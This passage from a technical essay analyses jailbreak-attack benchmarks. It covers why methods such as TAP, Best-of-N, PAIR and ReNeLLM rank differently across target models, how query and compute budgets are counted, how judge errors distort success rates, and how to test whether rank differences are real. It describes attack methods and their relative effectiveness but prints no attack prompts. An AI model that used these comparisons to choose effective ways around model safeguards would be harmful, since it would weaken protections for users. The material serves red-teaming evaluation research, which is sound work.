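| 50 | 60 | 92 | 60 | 72 |

With 25 tries, attack B leads by 12 points on the easier target, and attack A leads by 12 points on the harder one. The harder target weakens both attacks by the same factor, so neither attack is specially suited to either target.

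The order changes because the same number of tries falls at different points on the two attacks' curves. When success probabilities are small, halving them has nearly the same effect as halving the number of tries. Twenty-five tries with attack B on the harder target therefore succeed about as often as 12 or 13 on the easier one, and at 12 or 13 tries A is still ahead. Attack A has nearly reached its limit of 60 percent on both targets by 25 tries, so its success rate is only slightly lower on the harder one.

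B overtakes A at the 18th try on the easier target and at the 37th on the harder one. A leaderboard that allows between 18 and 36 tries would therefore rank the two methods in opposite orders on the two targets. With fewer tries A would lead on both targets, and with more tries B would. In the decomposition of success rates, a reversal at 25 tries counts as an attack-target interaction, even though it can happen without overfitting or any difference in how the targets refuse.

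This effect could contribute to the reversals between TAP and Best-of-N, but it cannot explain all of them. With 100 calls and the HarmBench requests, Best-of-N beats TAP on Llama 3.1 8B but loses to it by 30.5 points on GPT-4o. Best-of-N might need more calls on GPT-4o if that model is simply a harder target. But the two gpt-oss models are much harder than GPT-4o for TAP, and Best-of-N beats TAP on them by 34 and 48.5 points, so those targets must affect the two attacks differently.

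### How the curves differ on real targets

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured success curves for three attacks by running each one 10,000 times on each of 159 HarmBench requests. The first attack makes random changes to the letters of a request, as Best-of-N does. The second, ADV-LLM, is a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The third, Jailbreak-R1, is a model trained to rewrite requests using various strategies.

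On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM beat the random changes with one try but had fallen behind by 15. With 1,000 tries, HarmBench's classifier gave these success rates, in percent:

| Attack | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.97 | 98.66 |
| Random changes | 92.62 | 97.55 |
| ADV-LLM | 75.16 | 100.00 |

ADV-LLM is last on one target and first on the other. Its developers trained it on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, which probably explains much of this reversal.

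To describe how success probabilities vary over requests, Feng and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is approximately

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx cN^{-\alpha},$$

where *c* depends on both parameters. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero, so extra tries help slowly. On GPT-4.1-mini the fitted α is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. Ten times as many tries would therefore leave 69 percent of ADV-LLM's remaining requests still unbroken, compared with 43 percent for the random changes. This difference is what lets the random changes overtake ADV-LLM.

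The formula assumes that every request eventually succeeds. For attacks that can never succeed on some requests, Feng and colleagues add a fraction π of requests with zero probability of success, which limits the success rate to 1 − π. In the example above, π is 0.4 for Attack A.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average failure rate can follow a power law, *N*<sup>−α</sup>, when no single request does. If each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* tries fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The average failure rate falls more slowly because requests with tiny *p* keep failing after the easy ones have succeeded. It follows a power law only if there are enough of these hard requests. Llama 3 8B had too few, and Best-of-N's success on it did not follow a power law. The same attack can therefore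 have success curves of different shapes on different targets.

The attack also affects how success grows with repeated sampling. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adding an adversarial injected prompt can change this growth from slow and polynomial to exponential.

### Forecasts beyond the measured budget

Running every attack thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so a benchmark may have to estimate large-budget results from small ones. One simple way is to use each request's observed success frequency as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This underestimates success because a request with no successes in 100 tries is assigned zero probability. If its true probability were one in 500, it would have an 86 percent chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries.

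Feng and colleagues instead start from the measured success rate at *n* tries and extend it with the fitted α:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

With 100 tries per request, the method based on a beta distribution predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the simple method. These averages cover 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. The beta distribution failed a statistical test of fit in two of the 12 combinations and was borderline in one other.

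Better forecasts of success rates did not produce better rankings here. The simple method ranked the three attacks correctly for all four combinations of target and judge, despite its large errors. The improved method put random changes ahead of Jailbreak-R1 by 0.03 points on Llama 3.1 8B, where Jailbreak-R1 was ahead by 1.1. This small mistake shows that an average error of under two points is still too large to rank attacks that are nearly tied.

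In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the exponent changes gradually as the number of tries grows, so a value fitted to small numbers of tries would become less accurate at larger ones. Biroli also argues that the reported switch to exponential growth is caused by the limited number of requests in the test sets.

The same work distinguishes two kinds of attempt that are counted together in a single call budget. An attacker can try *N* variations of a prompt and draw *M* responses to each, for a total of *NM* calls to the target model. Further responses to one variation all depend on how good that variation is, while a new variation gives the attack a fresh chance. Two runs of 300 calls can therefore have different success rates if one uses 300 variations once each and the other uses 30 variations ten times each.

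Biroli's model has five parameters. When fitted to results with up to 100 variations, it successfully predicted results for up to 10,000. The main experiments used small open models and added noise to their internal representations of the prompts. A further test with changes to the text gave similar results. Biroli's model does not cover attacks that learn from earlier attempts, such as PAIR, so it cannot predict when they will overtake Best-of-N.

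### Counting computation instead of target calls

A budget measured in calls to the target model counts a response to a ready-made template the same as one that required a long search. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with *N* parameters over *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations.

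The comparison covered a template attack, PAIR and GCG. Each template attempt requires a response from the target and a verdict from the judge. PAIR also runs an attacker model. Each GCG step computes a gradient, tries 128 candidate strings on the target, and then samples a response.

The researchers allowed ten attempts per HarmBench request and recorded the average computation per request at the smallest budget that gave a success rate of at least 50 percent. The table gives the results for five of their targets, in trillions of operations. The first two targets are successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, and SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

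| Target | PAIR, 10 attempts | Templates, 10 attempts | PAIR, computation to 50% | Templates, computation to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 75% | 67% | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 79% | 90% | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 75% | 83% | 44.8 | 24.5 |

With ten attempts, PAIR ranks above the templates on three of these targets and below them on two. The templates need the least computation on all five, and also on the other four targets for which the study ran all three attacks. GCG needed the most computation on every target where it reached 50 percent.

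The ranking is more stable here when computation is counted because PAIR has to run its attacker model on every target. The extra computation puts PAIR at a consistent disadvantage, which outweighs the differences in how it and the templates perform on particular models. But one measure compares success rates at a fixed number of attempts, while the other compares the computation needed to reach a fixed success rate. Some of the change in order may come from that difference, and three attacks are too few to establish that counting computation generally makes rankings more stable.

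The broader advantage of prompting over optimization has more support. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four types of attack by the computation they used, across several model families. They fitted each attack's results with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Prompting-based attacks tended to be more efficient than optimization-based ones.

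An attack's score can also depend on how it divides its computation between optimizing the prompt and drawing responses. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one optimization step can take up to 100 times as much computation as drawing another response. With total computation held fixed, drawing more responses more than doubled a measure of their harmfulness. An optimization attack that draws only one response from its finished prompt may therefore look less efficient than it could be.

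Neither way of counting covers all the resources an attack uses. He and colleagues object to measuring computation because outsiders cannot know how much a closed model uses, and because equal computation can involve very different numbers of calls to the target. Those calls matter to a real attacker because services limit them and may suspend accounts that send suspicious prompts. But counting calls leaves out the price of tokens and the human work of designing templates.

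Counting only target calls leaves out calls to the attacker model. To reach a 60 percent success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with the JailbreakBench requests, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call but made an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but made 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM is therefore better for someone with little access to the target, and PAIR for someone whose main cost is running the attacker.

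For GCG, it is unclear even what counts as a target call. JailbreakBench counts every candidate string that GCG tries on the target, so it reports 256,000 queries per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues count each optimization step as one attempt, although a step includes 128 candidates. Their limit of ten steps is far below the 500 used in the comparison with Generation Exploitation, so GCG's low scores after ten attempts are weak evidence of what a full run would achieve.

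Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep target calls as the unit but reduce the credit for successes that need many of them. Their reason is that each call gives the target's operator another chance to detect the attack. If a success uses *K* calls after the first and the limit is *N*, its score is

$$1-0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2.$$

Failures score zero. A success on the first call therefore counts in full, and one that uses the whole budget counts as 0.8.

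Menon and Cheng compared GCG, PAIR and the single-attempt method PAP on three small open models. PAIR had a higher ordinary success rate than PAP on Vicuna (17 percent to 16.2) and Mistral (31 percent to 25). After the discount, PAIR fell behind PAP on both, with scores of 13.6 and 24.8. With or without the discount, GCG ranked first on these two models and PAP ranked first on the third, Zephyr.

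The new order of PAIR and PAP depends on the size of the penalty and on when the attack stops. PAIR used all 20 iterations in these experiments, so it lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, the largest possible penalty. If it had stopped at its first success, it would have lost less and could easily have beaten PAP on Mistral, where it trailed by 0.2 points.

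## Judges whose errors depend on the model and the attack

Every success rate on a leaderboard comes from a judge's verdicts, and automated judges make mistakes. They count some responses as successes that a careful human reader would count as failures, and vice versa. These errors can reverse the order of attacks on a target if they affect some attacks more than others. If they are equally common for every attack, they make the gaps between attacks look smaller but keep the order the same.

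### How judge errors change a success rate

Suppose an attack draws one response for each request. Let *a* be its true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the success criterion. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of real failures that it accepts. Real successes make up a fraction *a* of the responses and contribute TPR × *a* to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − *a* and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected success rate is therefore

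$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Take an attack X with a true success rate of 0.40 and an attack Y with a true rate of 0.30, and suppose both rates are the same on two targets. On the first target, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 for both attacks. On the second, Y's prompts make the model produce garbled text that the judge often mistakes for a harmful answer, so its FPR for Y rises to 0.35. The expected results are:

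| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, both targets | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Y, first target | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Y, second target | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.515 |

X scores higher on the first target and Y scores higher on the second, although X is the better attack on both. Any false positive rate above about 0.21 for Y would have produced this false reversal.

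On the first target, the judge's errors only shrink X's lead from 10 points to 8. When two attacks have the same TPR and FPR on a target, the expected gap between them is (TPR − FPR) × (*a*<sub>X</sub> − *a*<sub>Y</sub>), so the better attack still leads as long as TPR is larger than FPR. The judge can be much less accurate on one target than on another without reversing any ranks, provided that its TPR and FPR on each target are the same for all attacks.

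A judge can produce a false reversal even when its error rates are the same on every target. Suppose its false positive rate is 0.1 for attack X and 0.3 for attack Y, and its true positive rate is 0.9 for both. On a weak target where the true success rates are 0.80 for X and 0.70 for Y, the measured rates are 0.74 and 0.72, so X leads. On a resistant target where the true rates are 0.20 and 0.10, the measured rates are 0.26 and 0.36, so Y leads. X's true lead is 10 points on both targets, but more attempts fail on the resistant one, so Y's higher false positive rate inflates its score more there.

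A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two models and still make their success rates look different when they are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true success rate of 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, yet the expected measured success rates are 60 percent and 46 percent. This happens if, for instance, the judge's true positive and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.3 on the first model and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second.

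They also cite published signs that error rates vary. The developers of one attack noticed that two of their judges often mistook a safe style of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. Another team's judge counted responses as successful jailbreaks when they contained only an end-of-text marker. Attacks that use strings of nonsense may produce more misleading responses of this kind, which would raise the judge's false positive rate for those attacks.

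Drawing more responses per request also raises the chance that the judge wrongly counts the request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1 percent would accept at least one of 50 failed responses about 39.5 percent of the time if its errors were independent. A judge can therefore favor an attack that draws many responses over one that draws few, even if the judge is equally accurate on every response.

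### Correcting for judge errors

If TPR and FPR are known, rearranging the formula gives the true success rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For Y on the second target, the corrected rate is (0.515 − 0.35)/(0.9 − 0.35) = 0.30, which restores X's lead. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, with error rates estimated from a set of human-labeled responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the method assumes TPR is larger than FPR. If the two are equal, the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

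The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 100 requests, Y's measured rate on the second target has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Dividing by TPR − FPR, which is 0.55, raises this to 9 points, and uncertainty in the error rates adds more. X's true lead is only 10 points, so the corrected results could easily still rank X and Y in the wrong order.

The error rates must also fit the particular attack and target. If a benchmark measured them on the first target and reused them on the second, Y's corrected rate would be (0.515 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.52 and X's would be 0.40. The correction would widen Y's false lead from 9.5 points to 12.

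*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies comparisons of two models in which the same judge error rates are used to correct the verdicts on both. The bias from sharing error rates grows as the difference between the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate (TPR − FPR) shrinks. In one simulation, where this difference was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a worse estimate of the gap between the models than the uncorrected verdicts did.

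Fiedler found a similar failure with real models answering biology exam questions. One judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. For a second judge, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. A comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models favored the less accurate one with high confidence. The experiment did not involve jailbreaks, but the same calculation applies to any judge that accepts or rejects responses.

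### Checking judges against human labels

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' accuracy depends on the attack and the target model. They used 100 HarmBench requests and four open models, ranging in size from the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were repeated plain requests, PAIR, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, and Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

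People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labelers for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labelers' ratings and agreed with 95 percent of them on whether the response was harmful.

The researchers compared four automated judges on 2,746 responses, selected so that half were harmful for each combination of attack and target. Guessing would be right half the time. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for the largest Gemma model. It had agreed with about 93 percent of human labels in HarmBench's own validation.

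Stricter or looser thresholds would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four judges, scored a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a harmless one only 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would do so 50 percent of the time.

These errors changed the ranking of attacks in one of the study's comparisons. Best-of-N fell from first place to last when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted responses that are real successes. Best-of-N is especially prone to false successes because it makes so many attempts.

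Multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. In the earlier formula, precision is TPR × *a* divided by the measured rate, so the corrected rate is TPR × *a*. On the second target in the example, this gives 0.36 for X and 0.27 for Y. The order is right, but both rates are a tenth too low because the judge missed some successes. If it had missed a much larger share of X's successes than of Y's, the order could still have been wrong.

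The correction also treats each success as resting on a single accepted response. If an attack continues after its first accepted response, one of the later ones may be a real success. If the judge has a precision of 20 percent and its errors are independent, ten accepted responses would include at least one real success 89 percent of the time. For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted responses. Best-of-N's last place therefore shows that its first apparent success is unreliable, but is weaker evidence that the attack rarely works.

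The study's main limitation is that its human raters labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved them from labeling thousands of obvious refusals but also removed the cases that judges find easiest. A judge that correctly rejects 900 obvious refusals and guesses on 100 difficult responses would be about 95 percent accurate overall, but only about 50 percent accurate on the difficult ones.

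The labels are therefore better evidence that judges' accuracy on difficult responses varies with the attack and the target than of judges' overall error rates. The near-chance results do not mean that judges are wrong about half of all responses. The number of real successes StrongREJECT missed also can't be estimated from the labels, so they don't provide the error rates needed for a full correction.

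The overall precision is also unclear because the published counts and percentages disagree. The paper lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78 percent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent, but 5,205 is 78 percent of 6,642. The percentages were probably swapped, because Schwinn and colleagues describe fewer responses at each higher level of harm, so the top three of the five levels could not contain more than 60 percent of them. If the counts are right, only 22 percent of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were real successes.

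Judges have done much better in other tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compares six judges on 400 responses, including refusals, from five attacks on four models. The HarmBench classifier agreed with 88.3 percent of the human labels. The best judge, JADES, agreed with 92.3 percent and had a false positive rate of 5.8 percent. JADES splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. In a smaller check in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the HarmBench classifier was 82 percent accurate on one set of labels and 90 percent accurate on another.

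A judge can still do better than guessing when responses contain no explicit refusals. On a second set of 330 such responses, JADES was right 95.2 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 3.9 percent. But only 73 of the responses were real successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 78 percent of the time. All 330 responses came from one target, GPT-4o mini.

JailbreakBench's judging instructions were also tested on this second set, using a newer model than the benchmark's own, and the results show how errors can cancel out. Accuracy was 85.5 percent, but about a third of the responses judged successful were failures. The published figures imply that the judge accepted about 55 of the 73 successes and 30 of the 257 failures. Its measured success rate would be 26 percent, close to the true 22 percent, because the false successes roughly offset the successes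 it missed. The two kinds of error might not balance on another attack or target.

These tests give a better idea of judges' accuracy on ordinary collections of responses than *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. But their headline figures combine many attacks, so they could hide the differences that matter for rankings.

The judges' accuracy also depends on the request. Schwinn and colleagues raised the judges' average accuracy to 70 percent by keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement.

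### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 AdvBench requests and three judges. One is keyword matching, a word filter for refusal phrases. Another is a fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between responses, which accepts those it scores as risky. The third judge is Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. It decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (*s*) and convincing (*c*) it is. In the published StrongREJECT method, the combined score is

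$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

One attack translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the responses back into English. Its average success rate was 96.0 percent under keyword matching, 62.7 percent under the classifier and 2.7 percent under the StrongREJECT-style judge. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal, but they give no help with the harmful task.

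The StrongREJECT-style judge was more lenient than the classifier on some attacks, so it is not always the strictest of the three. DeepInception never succeeded under the classifier but averaged a 37.3 percent success rate under the StrongREJECT-style judge. PAP averaged 6.7 percent under the classifier and 52.7 percent under the StrongREJECT-style judge, the highest of any attack under that judge.

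The full table of results allows a comparison between changing the judge and changing the target. Under the StrongREJECT-style judge, the tie-corrected Kendall's tau between the Llama 2 and Qwen3 rankings is 0.49. On Qwen3, tau between that judge's ranking and the keyword ranking is −0.29, and the two rankings put 18 of the 28 pairs of attacks in opposite orders.

Across the whole table, tau averages 0.47 between two targets with the same judge and 0.09 between two judges on the same target, so changing the judge reorders the attacks more than changing the target does. Most of the disagreement is between the StrongREJECT-style judge and the other two, which agree fairly well with each other (average tau 0.54). The translation attack accounts for part of this disagreement. Without it, the tau of −0.29 on Qwen3 rises to −0.14.

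The choice of judge also affects how stable the rankings look from one target to another:

| Judge | Average tau between targets |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.78 |
| Keyword matching | 0.51 |
| StrongREJECT-style judge | 0.13 |

A judge that consistently gives high scores to one kind of response can make a leaderboard look stable. Under the classifier, the translation attack ranks first or second on every target, although the responses it got from Vicuna were mostly useless.

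These comparisons are rough. With 50 requests, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so chance could explain some of the reversals. The attacks had different budgets, and the judges did not always base their result on the same response to each request. Nobody has checked the StrongREJECT-style judge against human labels in this setting, and PAP and PAIR used that judge's underlying model while building prompts. Keyword matching is much cruder than the judges on recent leaderboards, which may disagree less with each other.

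Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate was zero under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100 percent under keyword matching, 80 percent under the classifier and 50 percent under the StrongREJECT-style judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the true rate at about 42 percent. Some accepted responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Judges that appear to agree on single responses can give very different results when an attack makes many attempts.

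Changing the number of attempts each attack gets can reverse a ranking even when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, under the StrongREJECT-style judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led DeepInception by 64 percent to 32. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and raised DeepInception from one response to five, DeepInception led by 66 percent to 16. Because both numbers changed at once, it is unclear which change mattered more. Some of DeepInception's gain could also be false positives, since the judge had five chances to accept a response by mistake.

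### Random and systematic errors

A random error is one the judge might not repeat if it evaluated the same response again. A systematic error recurs because something about the response misleads the judge. Random errors tend to average out over many requests and repeated verdicts, but systematic errors do not.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied randomness in judges' verdicts. They ran Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, which can give different verdicts on the same response when run at a temperature above zero. They collected up to ten verdicts on each jailbreak and, in the strictest version, counted a success only if all ten were "harmful".

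Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR falling from 96 to 80 percent. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points. Crescendo fell the most, from 86 to 32 percent, when all ten verdicts had to agree. Yet PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, whether the researchers required one verdict or ten.

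Even a fairly consistent judge can produce drops this large. A response that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of passing all of ten independent checks. If borderline responses are about equally common for every attack, a stricter rule lowers all the success rates without changing their order.

This is good evidence that random judge errors can distort success rates without making rankings useless. But the stable order involved only three attacks, and the two judges came from the same family. The researchers used only ten requests to test how much an attack's results vary between runs, and one Best-of-N result varied by 50 points.

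The experiment also had no human labels, so it could not detect systematic errors. At a temperature of zero, the judges gave the same verdict every time, but they could have been repeating the same mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found consistent but biased verdicts from judges that choose the better of two ordinary answers. Two of these judges had a reliability score above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts, yet they clearly favored answers in a particular position.

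Rerunning a judge and replacing it can have very different effects on a ranking. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on general leaderboards of language models. The main judge changed its verdict on about 5 percent of comparisons, but the same models stayed at the top in all ten runs. When Ayyagari compared this judge with two others on one of the leaderboards, Kendall's tau was between 0.42 and 0.64, which means the judges disagreed on the order of 18 to 29 percent of model pairs.

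In Ayyagari's experiments, random errors by the two less consistent judges changed the set of top models in about half of the comparisons between runs. Rerunning a judge can reveal this kind of instability, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Why a panel of judges can share the same mistake

A common way to handle unreliable judges is to ask several and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make mistakes on different responses, but badly if most of them misjudge the same ones.

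In the earlier example, the judge had an FPR of 0.35 for attack Y on the second target. If nine such judges made independent errors, a majority vote would count only 17 percent of Y's failures as successes. Y would still finish ahead of X, by 0.42 to 0.40, because each judge is so inaccurate on Y's failures. If the judges all made their mistakes on the same garbled responses, the majority would still accept 35 percent of Y's failures.

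In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a real panel of judges contains. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of statements, Kohli compared the models' verdicts with the majority opinion of 100 people.

The number of effective votes from *k* judges is

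$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always make the same mistakes. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

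Kohli did not study jailbreak evaluation, but Schwinn and colleagues found the same problem with their four safety judges. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Three of the judges had overall accuracies between 51 and 59 percent, but each was right on only 17 to 30 percent of the responses that the other three had all misclassified.

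## How to compare attack methods across several targets

Some rank reversals on a leaderboard reflect real differences between targets, while others arise by chance because the test used too few requests. In the four-method experiment by He and colleagues, each success rate comes from 100 requests. If two attacks have success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on *n* requests each, and chance affects them independently, the standard error of the gap is

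$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For ReNeLLM and TAP, in percentage points, this gives:

| Target | ReNeLLM minus TAP | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +36 | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +52 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | −19 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +42 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −22 | 6.4 |

Two equally strong attacks would differ by more than two standard errors only about one time in 20. All five gaps exceed this threshold, so under this judge and budget, whether ReNeLLM or TAP ranks higher depends on the target. By contrast, CodeAttack's two-point lead over ReNeLLM on GPT-5 is smaller than its standard error of 6.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

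Over all pairs of methods and pairs of targets, the table contains 24 reversals. Only ten have gaps larger than two standard errors on both targets, and all ten involve TAP against either ReNeLLM or CodeAttack. Even that threshold is too loose for the table's 30 gaps, because one or two would pass it by luck. Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests, leaves five reversals, all between Claude and another target.

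### Paired tests on the same requests

The formula above treats the two attacks as if they had faced different requests. They faced the same ones, so a paired test is more appropriate. Let *b* be the number of requests on which only the first attack succeeded and *c* the number on which only the second did. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with standard error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

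On Claude, ReNeLLM succeeded on 21 requests and TAP on 43. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is 4.1 points if TAP succeeded on all 21 of the requests that ReNeLLM did, and 7.7 points if the two attacks never succeeded on the same request. The published totals are consistent with both cases, so a leaderboard needs to publish the result for each request to let readers calculate the standard error.

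Pairing usually helps when AI models take ordinary tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that models with similar accuracy tend to get the same questions right, so comparing them question by question makes much smaller differences detectable. Attacks that work in different ways may overlap less in the requests they break. But even complete overlap could not settle whether CodeAttack is better than ReNeLLM on GPT-5. CodeAttack would have broken all 31 requests that ReNeLLM broke and two more, and chance alone would give both extra requests to the same attack half the time.

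### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can also report the range of ranks that each attack could plausibly hold. One way to estimate this range is the bootstrap, which draws a new list of requests at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ranks the attacks again. Each drawn request keeps the results of every attack on it. After thousands of draws, the share in which an attack comes first, second and so on shows how stable its rank is.

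In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks that had 173 entries at the time. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2 percent, but they came first in only 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the draws, while the third-place entry came first in 26.4 percent. Thirteen entries belonged to the leading group.

The same work estimates that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high. This is the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised. The bias should be larger on jailbreak leaderboards because they use fewer requests. If three attacks each have a true success rate of 50 percent and chance affects them independently, the best score will be about 4.2 points too high on average with 100 requests per attack. Reducing that bias to below one point would take about 1,800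 requests per attack.

The ordinary bootstrap works badly for nearly tied attacks because it treats a small gap produced by chance in the original data as real. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues therefore draw fewer requests than the original list contains, usually 63 from a list of 100. These smaller samples are noisier, so nearly tied attacks switch ranks more often.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build rank intervals from pairwise tests. An attack's best possible rank is one plus the number of attacks significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of attacks minus the number significantly worse than it. In simulations with ties, these intervals contained the true ranks 98 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for bootstrap intervals.

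Applying their method to the four attacks gives the following 95 percent intervals. The intervals use the unpaired standard errors because the results for individual requests are not public.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1 | 2–4 |
| CodeAttack | 2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| TAP | 3 | 3–4 | 1 | 2–3 | 1 |
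| Best-of-N | 4 | 3–4 | 4 | 4 | 2–4 |

TAP ranks clearly first on GPT-5 and Claude, and clearly in the bottom half on both gpt-oss models. On Claude, the data don't show any order among the other three methods. More conservative exact tests would widen CodeAttack's intervals on gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 and Gemini and leave the others unchanged.

### The ceiling that sample size puts on tau

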